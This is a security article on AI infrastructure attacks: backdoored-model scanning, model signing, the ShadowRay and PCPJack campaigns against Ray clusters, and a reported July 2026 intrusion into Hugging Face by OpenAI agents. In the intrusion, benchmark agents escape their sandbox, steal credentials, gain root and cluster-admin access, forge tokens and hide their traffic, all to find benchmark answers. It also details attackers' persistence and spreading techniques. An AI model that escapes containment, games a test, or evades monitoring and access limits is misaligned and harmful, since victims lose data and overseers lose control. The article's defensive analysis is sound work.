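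Microsoft researchers presented a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that can detect poisoned models without advance knowledge of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner extracts fragments of these examples and tests whether any of them make the model behave unusually. It needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. Subtle behaviour, such as giving slightly worse advice to certain users, is harder to detect.

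### What signatures and records can prove

A company can detect a replaced model file with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. But an attacker who can replace the model may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. The publisher can solve this problem with a digital signature, made by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a changed file.

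In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. The signature covers every file in a model's folder, so verification also fails if someone alters a script or settings file.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them, but files that were already harmful can also be validly signed. The table applies this to the attacks above, assuming that the loading program checks the model's signature and refuses to load the model if the check fails.

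| Change | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| IBM's replacement of a registered model | Yes |
| Sleepy Pickle code added to a signed model file | Yes |
| The same code in another pickle file that the program loads | No, unless that file must be signed too |
| Weights or replies altered in memory after loading | No |
| A training run sabotaged before the checkpoint was signed | No |
| A malicious model signed with a stolen key | No |

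The third row matters because, as Trail of Bits explains, hidden code in a file that contains no model can still alter any model the same program loads.

Sabotaged training is harder to deal with, because the company itself signs the damaged checkpoint. It can help to record the model's provenance, including the data, code, software versions and starting checkpoint used to make it, and the account that ran the job. If the former colleagues' account of what happened at ByteDance is right, comparing the hashes of the installed PyTorch files with the official ones would have exposed the altered file months earlier.

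Code inside the training process can falsify the record by reporting the expected hashes, just as the alleged ByteDance scripts reported normal values to the dashboard. A separate system that the process cannot change should therefore inspect the files and keep the record. Even that system would not detect a function replaced only in memory.

A developer can check for such changes by repeating a short stretch of training from an earlier checkpoint on a clean machine and comparing the results. GPUs can produce slightly different results for the same calculation, so the developer has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The repeated run also needs the same data in the same order, which the alleged change to ByteDance's data loading would have made impossible. If the earlier checkpoint was already damaged, both runs will start with the same damage and the comparison won't reveal it.

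## Ray clusters taken over, 2023 to 2026: persistence and spread in real attacks

Since 2023, criminals have repeatedly taken over clusters that run Ray, the program vLLM uses to spread work over several machines. Most of these attackers didn't have to steal a password or exploit a bug, because Ray runs any job it receives and, until late 2025, the open-source version had no login. Anyone who could reach a cluster's control port could use all its machines.

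### What Ray does

Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Anyscale leads its development. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, developers use it to process data and to train and serve models, on anything from one machine to thousands. Ray divides a Python program into tasks and assigns them to machines with spare capacity. One machine, the head node, keeps track of the others. It also runs an interface for submitting jobs and a dashboard, which is a web page that shows the cluster's machines and jobs. A job can be a Python program or an ordinary system command.

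Ray's *Security* page warns that Ray runs whatever code it is given and does not distinguish a training experiment from a malware installation. Ray also does not isolate jobs in the same cluster from each other or limit what each developer can do there, so teams that need to be kept apart should use separate clusters.

### The dispute over the missing login

In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but rejected the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which was that the job interface required no login.

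Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray is designed to run code remotely. Anyone who can send requests to the dashboard is already allowed to run code on the cluster, so they gain nothing from the supposed flaw. In Anyscale's view, operators are responsible for keeping strangers from reaching the cluster. The company had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect their network security. It still promised to add one later as an extra layer of protection.

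OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 but marks it as disputed. Oligo Security found that many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws, so companies that relied on those tools got no warning. There was also no fixed version to install.

Anyscale's argument works for a cluster on an isolated network. But Oligo points out that Ray's Kubernetes guide encouraged people to open the dashboard on every network interface, which exposes it to the internet if no firewall blocks access. Some operators may therefore have exposed their clusters by following the guide.

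Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication, in which every machine in the cluster and every user's program must present a shared secret. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledges that open-source Ray had enforced no such check before. The feature was off unless the operator enabled it, and the security company VulnCheck recorded that default as a new flaw with a severity score of 9.3.

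| Ray version | Release | Token login |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | | None |
| 2.52.0 | November 2025 | Optional, off by default |
| 2.59.0 | October 2026 | On by default when a script starts a cluster on its own machine |
| 2.61 | Not yet released in late November 2026 | On by default for all clusters |

Under the 2.59 rules, an operator who starts a cluster by hand without creating a token still gets an open cluster, although Ray prints a warning. Old versions are also still widely used. According to pepy.tech's *ray* page, eight versions from 2.53 to 2.58, all with the login off by default, made up more than half of downloads in one recent quarter. The figures include downloads by automated builds, so they don't show how many clusters run these versions.

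Like the shared key NVIDIA added to TensorRT-LLM, the token does little against an intruder who is already inside, because every node needs the same one. Ray normally stores it as plain text in a file, and it never expires.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

Oligo disclosed the first known attacks on Ray clusters in March 2024 and called them ShadowRay. The oldest trace was a remote shell, a command-line session controlled by the attacker, from 5 September 2023, almost three months before Ray's missing login was publicly disclosed as a flaw. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* entry lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations among the victims.

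Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. Most contained a remote shell or a cryptocurrency miner. The machines held passwords to production databases, private SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. One Ray installation had administrator rights over its Kubernetes cluster. On some clusters, an intruder could have read or changed users' requests to a model as they arrived.

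There is less evidence of what the attackers took. Ray's job histories show that the attackers repeatedly read the file containing password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to guess. They also took computing time. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a cryptocurrency mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo shows that the attackers could reach databases, models and tokens, but not that anyone copied or used them.

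Oligo's best-known figure, almost a billion dollars, is an estimate of what the machines and their computing power were worth. Oligo based it on the clusters it had seen and on Amazon's rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for one GPU machine. The figure doesn't measure the attackers' earnings or the victims' losses.

Anyscale responded with a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are reachable from outside. The company warned that a clean result did not guarantee that the ports were unreachable, because a firewall might route traffic in ways the tool did not test.

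### ShadowRay 2.0: from one job to every machine

In November 2025, Oligo found a different group exploiting the same missing login. The group called itself IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reconstruct its methods from its scripts and the job histories on victims' dashboards.

The attackers began by sending a tiny job to many internet addresses. The job contained a command to contact a free service that security testers use to detect such callbacks. When a machine made contact, the attackers knew it had run their command and was open. They later sent these test jobs from captured clusters too, which let the campaign spread from victim to victim.

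Next, they submitted jobs that identified the machine's operating system, user account and hardware. Some scripts continued only if the machine had at least four processors, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. When a script failed, Ray's job log recorded the reason. The attackers could read the log as easily as the owner could, so they corrected their scripts and tried again. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that a language model wrote some of the code, because it contained explanatory comments and pointless messages that a human attacker would probably have left out.

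The attackers used Ray's scheduler to reach the rest of the cluster. Ray lets developers run a task on a particular machine, such as the one that holds its data. The attackers' script got a list of all working nodes from Ray and assigned a copy of the malicious task to each one. It needed no further passwords and did not have to search the internal network. A few lines of Python were enough to run code on every Ray node, whereas at Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers needed several steps to get from one pod to the cluster's secrets.

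One captured cluster had more than a thousand active nodes. Lumelsky and Elbaz put its rental price at $3 million a year in one place and $4 million in another.

The attackers also opened remote shells, in which the victim's machine connects out to the attacker's server and waits for commands. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop this. One shell stayed open for 22 hours. Others connected to several ports, which could mean the attackers wanted a backup or that more than one group was on the machine.

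### Staying on the machine

A Ray job eventually ends, and a remote shell closes when the connection drops. The attackers therefore made four kinds of changes to the operating system.

| Change | How it restores access | Repair that does not remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | Downloads and runs the attackers' latest script every 15 minutes | Stopping the miner or restarting Ray |
| System service | Starts the malicious program with the machine | Rebooting |
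| Login script | Runs commands when a particular user opens a command line | Deleting the scheduled task |
| Added SSH key | Lets the attackers log in without a password | Changing the user's password |

The attackers tried to add their SSH key to several accounts and eventually succeeded with root. The system services had names such as "health-monitor" and "dns-filter", which an administrator might expect to see.

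The scheduled task fetched its script from GitLab, a site for sharing code, so the attackers could update every infected machine within minutes by editing one file. GitLab removed their account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. The attackers resumed on GitHub five days later, and when GitHub removed that account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours. These removals cut off scheduled tasks that pointed to the old address, but would not have affected SSH keys the attackers had added or programs already running.

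Wiping and rebuilding a machine removes all four changes, although an altered model in storage would survive. But if the rebuilt cluster is still open to the internet, the attackers will find it again with their next round of test jobs. Running Ray in an ordinary container helps, because changes to system files usually stay inside the container and disappear when the operator replaces it. That protection fails if the container has access to the host's disk.

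### Hidden mining and rival gangs

The attackers made most of their visible profit from mining. To keep owners from noticing, they renamed the mining program to look like part of the Linux kernel or a Python process. The program sent its results over an encrypted connection on the port that secure websites use.

One script counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested 60% of them from Ray, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue. The limit applied to the whole cluster, so individual machines could still be very busy. On the cluster with more than a thousand nodes, about 60% were running at full processor load. An owner watching the average might have missed this, but it would have been visible on any affected machine.

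GPU mining was harder to see from Ray's dashboard. On one cluster of NVIDIA A100s, which rent for $3–4 an hour each, programs were using 23.9 GB of GPU memory while the dashboard showed no GPU activity. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute this to a miner hidden from Ray. A loaded but idle model could produce the same readings, so they are weak evidence on their own. In the GitHub phase, however, the attackers used a script that checked for a GPU and installed a miner designed for it.

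Several gangs competed for the same clusters. IronErn440's scripts stopped rival miners by name, as well as any other program using more than 25% of a processor, except the group's own. The 25% rule would also stop many training jobs. The scripts blocked connections to rival mining pools and changed firewall rules to keep other attackers out. The group also used captured machines to flood other servers with connections, apparently including rival pools. An owner might notice failed jobs or complaints from outside before noticing the mining.

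### What the attackers took and what they could reach

Lumelsky and Elbaz report one clear theft of credentials. The attackers found the password to a MySQL database in a job's environment variables and configuration files and sent it out. The password gave full administrative access to the database, which served a production application. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say whether the attackers then copied or changed any data there.

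| Item | First ShadowRay campaign | ShadowRay 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Taken | Taken |
| Password hashes | Taken | No theft reported |
| Database passwords | Exposed | Taken in at least one case |
| Cloud credentials and other service tokens | Exposed | Exposed; attackers searched for Amazon credentials |
| Models and company data | Exposed | Exposed |

The largest exposure was a shared folder with a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets, covering several years of work. According to a caption, the archive would expand to petabytes, but that would require compression of more than 4,000 to one. One remote shell stayed open long enough to copy the archive, which would have taken 22 hours at about 24 Mbit/s. Lumelsky and Elbaz found no evidence that anyone copied it. They also saw private models stored as pickle files on other compromised machines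 and say only that attackers could have stolen them.

The number of victims is unknown. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, and some later summaries describe all of them as compromised. Their post says that only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and that some were decoys. Counts of Ray servers also vary widely with the method. In March 2024, when Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) listed 315 affected hosts. Part of the gap could arise because a single internet address can lead to a cluster of many machines.

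### CVE-2025-62593: reaching Ray through a developer's browser

Anyscale's argument that Ray didn't need a login depended on keeping outsiders off the network. CVE-2025-62593, a flaw published in November 2025, let an attacker's web page reach a copy of Ray that was not exposed to the internet.

Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where only programs on the same machine can contact it. A web browser is one of those programs. Ray tried to refuse browsers by checking the line in each request that identifies the sender's software, and rejected any request where this line began with "Mozilla", as browsers' usually do. But Firefox and Safari let a web page's script change that line. (Chrome does not.)

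Browsers also restrict how a page from one site can communicate with another. The researchers who found the flaw got around this restriction with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker first points a web address at their own server and then at the visitor's machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so the attacker's page can submit a job to the local copy of Ray. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that an attacker could run commands on the developer's machine if the developer visited a malicious page or received a malicious advertisement.

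Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies three days to act. CISA did not describe the attacks, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

There was an earlier sign of exploitation. Bitsight's *RondoDox Botnet* examines a network of hijacked machines whose operators used 174 different exploits, some before the flaws had official identifiers. A summary by HEAL Security names CVE-2025-62593 as one of these. Botnets usually send their exploits straight to servers, so the operators may have been attacking Ray servers on the internet rather than developers' browsers, but the public accounts do not establish which.

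The right fix depends on how the attacker reaches the server. Upgrading to Ray 2.52.0 stops the browser attack, and Saglam calls it the entire remedy for this flaw. But a server running 2.52.0 still accepts jobs from strangers if it is open to the internet and nobody has enabled token authentication. Saglam recommends enabling it on developers' machines as well as in production.

### PCPJack: a worm that collects credentials

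On 28 April 2026, researchers found a worm that could spread through open Ray clusters but did not mine cryptocurrency. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* names the worm after its first action, removing tools left by TeamPCP, the group behind the March compromise of LiteLLM. The worm reports to its operator whether the removal succeeded. SentinelLABS suspects that the operator once belonged to TeamPCP but has no evidence of this.

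The worm gets its targets partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training data. It tries to exploit known flaws in web software and looks for open Docker, Kubernetes, Redis, MongoDB and Ray services, both on the internet and inside the victim's network. When it finds an open Ray cluster, it submits a job that collects credentials and downloads the rest of the worm.

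On each machine, the worm searches environment variables, configuration files and cryptocurrency wallets, and checks the history of code repositories for passwords that developers have deleted. It also requests cloud credentials from Amazon's metadata service, but uses only a method that the newer version of the service refuses. A second set of tools on the operator's server looks for OpenAI and Anthropic keys and reads the environment variables of other running processes. The operator could use these tools to steal keys from an inference engine or training job on the same machine, even if that software had no flaw of its own.

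The worm uses what it collects to spread. It reads users' SSH settings and command histories to find machines they log in to, then tries the stolen keys on them. In Kubernetes, it uses the pod's service-account token to list other pods and run commands in them. If the account cannot run commands but can read stored secrets, the worm steals the secrets instead. It also tries to start a container with access to the host's disk. After one search of the internal network, it leaves a marker file and does not repeat the search, probably to avoid setting off alerts.

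To persist, the worm installs a system service that looks like a monitoring tool if it has root access. Otherwise, it creates scheduled tasks, one of which checks every five minutes that the worm is running. The second set of tools installs a separate backdoor under a name that resembles Linux's daily software update.

SentinelLABS found all this by analysing the code, which shows what the operator wanted and built. SentinelLABS does not report how many machines the worm infected or how many of them ran Ray, so this evidence does not measure the harm.

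### Why mining and credentials dominate the record

Mining suits an attacker who has captured many unfamiliar machines, because the same program works on all of them and earns money without a buyer. Credentials are nearly as convenient, because a script can recognise a key by its format. Stealing a model takes more work, since the attacker has to find out what it does and who would want it. PCPJack's operator had access to the same kinds of machines as the miners but took only credentials, which suggests that at least one experienced attacker considered them more valuable than computing time, or safer to take.

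The record of attacks on Ray clusters over-represents those that are easy to notice. Mining keeps processors busy, raises cloud bills and leaves accounts in public mining pools, while copying a model can leave much less evidence. Oligo's evidence came largely from job histories on open dashboards, which record the job that opened a remote shell but not necessarily the commands typed into it afterwards. A careful thief who wanted one company's model would also have had good reason not to install a miner, because it could reveal the break-in.

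Rival gangs make the record even less reliable. IronErn440 stopped its competitors' programs, and PCPJack deletes TeamPCP's files, so the intruder an operator finds may have removed the traces of an earlier one. An operator who finds a miner on a Ray cluster should therefore replace every credential it could read and treat the cluster's models and data as exposed, even if the miner shows no sign of stealing anything.

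## From one data-processing worker to several clusters: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Researchers pieced together the attacks on Ray clusters from job histories and the attackers' scripts, which left many gaps. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose AI models carried it out, published detailed reports. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the benchmark's 898 tasks may be impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them.

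OpenAI ran the models as agents, programs in which a model works towards a goal by issuing commands and reading the results. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet, where they looked for the benchmark's answers. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers.

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is Hugging Face's own timeline of the intrusion. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Some of these took place on an outside code-testing service that the agents had broken into and used as a base. Hugging Face could reconstruct so much because it recovered some of the agents' logs from that service. The timeline describes a single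 agent, but OpenAI's records show many, which worked on separate test tasks and shared credentials and techniques. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

### A dataset that returned the worker's secrets

The agents began with 14 Hugging Face user credentials that they found in a public dataset. These credentials let them upload files to the hub. Hugging Face can show visitors the first few rows of an uploaded dataset. To extract those rows, a program called a worker opens the dataset in a pod on Hugging Face's production Kubernetes system.

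The first attack abused the worker's permission to read its own files. The agents uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in a different file on the same machine, and the agents' file pointed to the place where Linux keeps a running program's environment variables. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, three minutes after the upload, the worker read the variables and returned them as if they were the dataset's first rows. They included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agents used the same trick to read the worker's source code, which helped them look for further flaws.

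A filter in Hugging Face's dataset library stopped an earlier attempt. The agents had told a worker to fetch its data from the metadata service, which would have returned cloud credentials. The library accepted only addresses on Hugging Face itself and refused the request, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. But the filter checked only web addresses, so it never examined the later request, which read a local file. To block that request, the loader would have needed a second check that rejected references to files outside the dataset.

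A worker with no passwords in its environment variables would also have had much less to leak. Hatagale recommends giving programs short-lived credentials without using environment variables, since every process a program starts normally inherits that program's variables.

### Running code on 41 workers

The agents had stolen secrets without running any code at Hugging Face. To run code there, they used a second flaw, in how the loader handled files that describe where each piece of a dataset begins. One field should have contained a number, but the loader treated it as a template and ran any Python code in it, much as SGLang did with chat templates.

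The first command ran on a worker at 16:07 UTC, eleven and a half hours after the first leak. It had the worker's permissions, which included access to the production network and a service-account token.

The agents could not connect to the workers directly from their outside base, so they planted a script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. A worker has to communicate with the hub to do its job, so the script used a connection that Hugging Face had to allow. OpenAI counts 41 workers that ran the agents' code.

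The agents also passed commands and stolen data through other public services, including text-sharing sites. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out that such traffic does not trigger alarms based on a site's reputation, because these sites have good reputations.

The security company HiddenLayer was monitoring the hub and copied 510 files from two public datasets that the agents used, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The files include the agents' tools, the output of their commands and material stolen from Hugging Face, much of it intact. They cover less than nine hours, from the evening of 11 July, but the agents gained most of their access in that time, so the copies are valuable independent evidence. Other people could also have copied the stolen files while they were public.

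### From the worker to its node

The agents' script collected temporary credentials for the node's cloud role from the metadata service. As in Wiz's 2024 test of Hugging Face, pods could reach this service, and the credentials let the agents use the node's permissions in the cluster.

Those permissions were fairly narrow. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, could read information about the node and the worker's pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings of the cluster and for stored secrets.

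Another agent got further by using a node's normal ability to request new service-account tokens for the pods it runs. One of these pods belonged to a storage driver, an add-on that connects pods to disks and other storage. The driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agent requested the driver's token and used it to start a privileged pod, which has few of the usual container restrictions, and gave that pod access to the node's disk. From there it became root on the node. noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline puts this at 19:53 UTC, less than four hours after the first command.

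Storage drivers need some unusual permissions, but Hugging Face acknowledges that this one had too many. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* notes that Hugging Face also had no rule against privileged pods. Excessive permissions are a common problem. Unit 42 warns that Kubernetes services and add-ons install system pods with powerful permissions on many nodes, so an intruder who takes over an ordinary node may find a powerful token on it.

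OpenAI says that in the last step the agent instead used the kubelet, the program that manages pods on each node, to enter a privileged pod that was already running. The agent gains root access to the node in both accounts, but the difference affects which defence would have worked.

Trinh and Nguyen (2023) had already published a way to get from a pod to control of a whole cluster on Amazon's service. In a note added in August 2026, they wrote that the agent had followed the same path.

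### One credential for several clusters

Late on 11 July, the agents read a stored secret that contained 136 keys. One belonged to a connector, a program that links a cluster to the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to all its clusters.

Hugging Face had used this key for several clusters and had put the connector's account in a built-in Kubernetes group whose members have unlimited rights. These mistakes let the agents use a key from one cluster to act as an administrator on others. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents gained control of two clusters within one second. The access tool also listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations for them.

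The agents needed new flaws to get into the first worker. After that, according to trackr.live, almost every step used credentials that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept or permissions that the company had already granted. A software update would not have removed most of these weaknesses.

OpenAI estimates that the agents went from running code in one pod to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. They were this fast partly because they took so many actions. By noze's figures, 7,677 of the recovered actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July. Most actions in the campaign made no progress, but the agents could try many routes and return to earlier ones when they got stuck.

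### The company VPN and the code repositories

Another of the 136 keys let machines join Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects the company's computers as if they were on one private network. Hugging Face used the key for the temporary machines that test new code. The key was reusable, so any machine that had it could join.

Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, reports that the agents enrolled 181 nodes with the key. These were machines they added to the network, not Hugging Face machines they took over. On the evening of 12 July, the agents enrolled their outside base, which could then reach systems that Hugging Face had closed to the public internet.

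These systems included the company's private code repositories. The agents had also stolen a key for an automated GitHub account that could both read and change code, and shortly before 01:00 UTC on 13 July they downloaded four repositories. They altered one private repository and opened a draft pull request, which made Hugging Face's automated build system contact an outside address. This confirmed that they could run code on the build system.

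Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a released product. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, unless the review describes what remained after the temporary branch disappeared.

Tailscale found no flaw in its own software, but writes that it should have been able to prevent the intrusion anyway. Among other measures, it recommends letting test machines prove their identity with short-lived credentials, so there is no reusable key to steal. It also suggests a proxy that holds the keys and adds them to approved requests, so programs never have access to them. Tailscale sells such a proxy and says it would have kept the agents from reading the 136 keys. An intruder inside the network could still have sent requests through the proxy, but the proxy would have logged them.

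### Forged tokens

One of the stolen secrets was the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens for some of its internal services, which was more useful than a password or an ordinary token.

A signed token contains its holder's identity, permissions and expiry time. The service that receives it checks the signature but usually does not check with the company's login system that the token was issued there. A stolen token gives an attacker only its holder's access until it expires, but an attacker who steals the private signing key can create correctly signed tokens for any user.

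By 09:50 UTC on 12 July, the agents had a forged token that Hugging Face's internal storage service accepted. They used such a token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, an older benchmark related to ExploitGym. The agents did not need the user's password or tokens, so the user could not have prevented the theft by changing them.

A stolen signing key is a form of persistence that doesn't require the intruder to leave a program on the victim's machines. Rebuilding a machine removes scheduled tasks like those on the Ray clusters, but the victim cannot delete a key copied to the intruder's computer. Forged tokens may expire within minutes, but the intruder can make more with the key.

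To end this access, the company has to make every service reject tokens signed with the old key. Genuine tokens signed with that key also stop working, so every program that uses one needs a new token. Replacing a stolen provider key, as LiteLLM's users had to do, affects only the programs that use that key.

OpenAI had the same problem on its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found a signing key and code for forging tokens that earlier agents had left in an internal service. They used these to make a new token and regain administrator access, without relying on any program the earlier agents had left running.

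Companies can keep signing keys in a separate service or device that signs tokens on request but never releases the key, as Hatagale recommends. An intruder with access could still get tokens signed but could not copy the key, so removing them from the network would also stop them from making new tokens.

### How much the agents controlled

The two companies' reports agree on the general course of the intrusion, but published accounts differ on its extent.

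| Measure | OpenAI's report | Published accounts of Hugging Face's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes with root access | At least one | Eleven |
| Clusters | Administrator-equivalent, read-only access to one, and a privileged pod in another | Full administrator access to several |
| Customer content | Rows and files from private datasets | Five datasets |

OpenAI's "at least one" is a minimum, so it is consistent with the figure of eleven nodes. Hatagale describes a group of self-replacing privileged pods on those nodes, so deleting the pods one by one would not have removed the agents.

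The two descriptions of the clusters may also be compatible. The connector's key allowed changes on any cluster that accepted it, but OpenAI may have counted only the agents' actions that appear in its records. Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure on 16 July that the intruder had reached several internal clusters. The safest conclusion is that the agents had the means to control several clusters and are known to have used high-level access on at least two.

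Hugging Face says the five datasets appear to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical details of searches on the dataset server. They also read an internal database, but network records rule out bulk copying from it, according to noze.

The credentials the agents obtained could have exposed much more. OpenAI says they included database passwords, tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, cloud keys and dozens of keys for outside services. The theft of customer data may therefore have been limited more by what the agents were looking for than by Hugging Face's defences. An extortion group with the same access would probably have searched for private models and personal data.

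OpenAI and Hugging Face both have a stake in how the intrusion is described, but several facts support their accounts. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. HiddenLayer had separately collected its files while the intrusion was under way.

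### What held, and why nobody received an urgent alert

Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or apps, and found its published packages and container images clean. According to noze, the packages and images matched their expected fingerprints, which is stronger evidence than a search that finds nothing suspicious. Tampering was a serious possibility, because Wiz's researchers could have overwritten customers' app images in 2024.

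Permissions in the cloud account also limited the damage. Hatagale reports that the agents tested destructive actions in a mode that checks for permission without carrying out the action. When they tried to make real changes to the cloud account, the provider refused. They did change other Hugging Face systems, by starting pods and editing a repository.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security signals. This system correctly linked several signals to an attack but did not rate the attack as severe enough to page the engineer on call. The busiest part of the intrusion fell on a weekend, when fewer people were likely to be looking at ordinary alerts. Hugging Face has since changed the system so that a severe alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

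Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour involved. This is plausible, since most of the techniques were familiar. But Hugging Face's tools detected the attack, so better detection rules alone might not have shortened it.

The agents also made the investigation harder by compressing and scrambling much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered. A company that stopped there would have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

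Hugging Face needed AI to work through so many records, but the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

### Four defences and the steps they would have stopped

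Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened its rules on which pods may start and, according to noze, blocked pods across the cluster from reaching the metadata service. These repairs and current guidance suggest four defences against the later steps.

| Defence | Step it would have stopped | What it would have left open |
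|---|---|---|
| Blocking pods from the metadata service | Using the worker to get the node's identity | The worker's own token and environment variables |
| Refusing privileged pods | Starting a pod with access to the node's disk | Privileged pods that were already running |
| Separate credentials for each cluster | Using one connector key on several clusters | The cluster where the agents found the key |
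| Default-deny egress | Contacting outside services from a worker | Messages through Hugging Face's own datasets |

Operators can block pods' access to the metadata service with the "hop limit" that Wiz recommends or with a Kubernetes network policy, a rule about which addresses pods may contact. KubeQuest, a study site, warns that each policy covers only one namespace, or named section of a cluster. If an operator forgets a namespace, its pods can still get the node's credentials. A firewall rule on the node covers its pods in every namespace.

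Microsoft's Azure can manage such a firewall rule automatically. Microsoft warns that someone with command-line access to the node can change the rule, so it also recommends disabling remote logins or refusing privileged pods. Some add-ons don't work with the rule because they need the metadata service, so an operator has to check them before turning the rule on.

Blocking the service might not have protected Hugging Face's other clusters. OpenAI writes that the agents read the connector's key with a worker's service-account token. If so, they did not need the node's identity for that step, and Hugging Face would also have had to stop the worker's account from reading that key.

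Kubernetes can refuse privileged pods through admission control, which inspects a request to the control interface after the caller's permissions are checked and before the request is carried out. Operators can use admission control to enforce the standards Kubernetes publishes for pods. With a rule against privileged pods, the storage driver's permission to create pods would not have been enough to start one with access to the node's disk.

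The rule needs exceptions because a storage driver usually runs as a privileged pod itself, so operators often exempt the namespace that contains such add-ons. At Hugging Face, the stolen token could create pods in any namespace, so the agents might have used the exempt one. The operator therefore also has to narrow the driver's role, as Unit 42 recommends.

Admission control inspects requests to the cluster's control interface, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, that interface can be bypassed, for example by sending commands directly to the kubelet. This gap matters if OpenAI's account of the takeover is right, because an intruder who enters an existing privileged pod this way does not have to create a new one. The operator therefore also needs to restrict access to the kubelet.

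If each cluster had its own connector key, the key the agents found would have worked only on the cluster it came from. Each key should also carry only the rights the connector needs. Hatagale also recommends that the access tool stop showing its full list of clusters to any single connected program. The agents could still have searched for another way into the other clusters, but they would have had to repeat much of the work for each one.

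A **default-deny egress** policy stops pods from contacting anything the operator hasn't allowed. *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (dylanmtaylor.pages.dev, 2025) recommends starting with such a policy, then allowing only the connections each pod needs and leaving out the metadata service. One policy can then provide two of the four defences. A network rule also applies to code that an intruder has planted in the pod, unlike Hugging Face's address filter, which worked inside the dataset library.

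The rule would have cut the workers off from the text-sharing sites and other outside services. Once the agents had root on a node, only a firewall elsewhere on the network could have enforced it. Even that firewall would not have stopped the agents' outside machine from joining the VPN, because that machine was not on Hugging Face's network.

A bandwidth limit of the kind Anthropic uses for model weights would not have helped much either. Even at 1 Mbit/s, the 731 MB file would have taken just over an hour and a half to copy.

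The hub was the hardest channel to close, because the workers had to read datasets from it. Hugging Face could let workers read from the hub but not upload to it, which would have blocked the script's uploads. It could also check the rows that workers return to visitors for passwords and tokens, which might have caught the leak at 04:38, before the agents had run any code.
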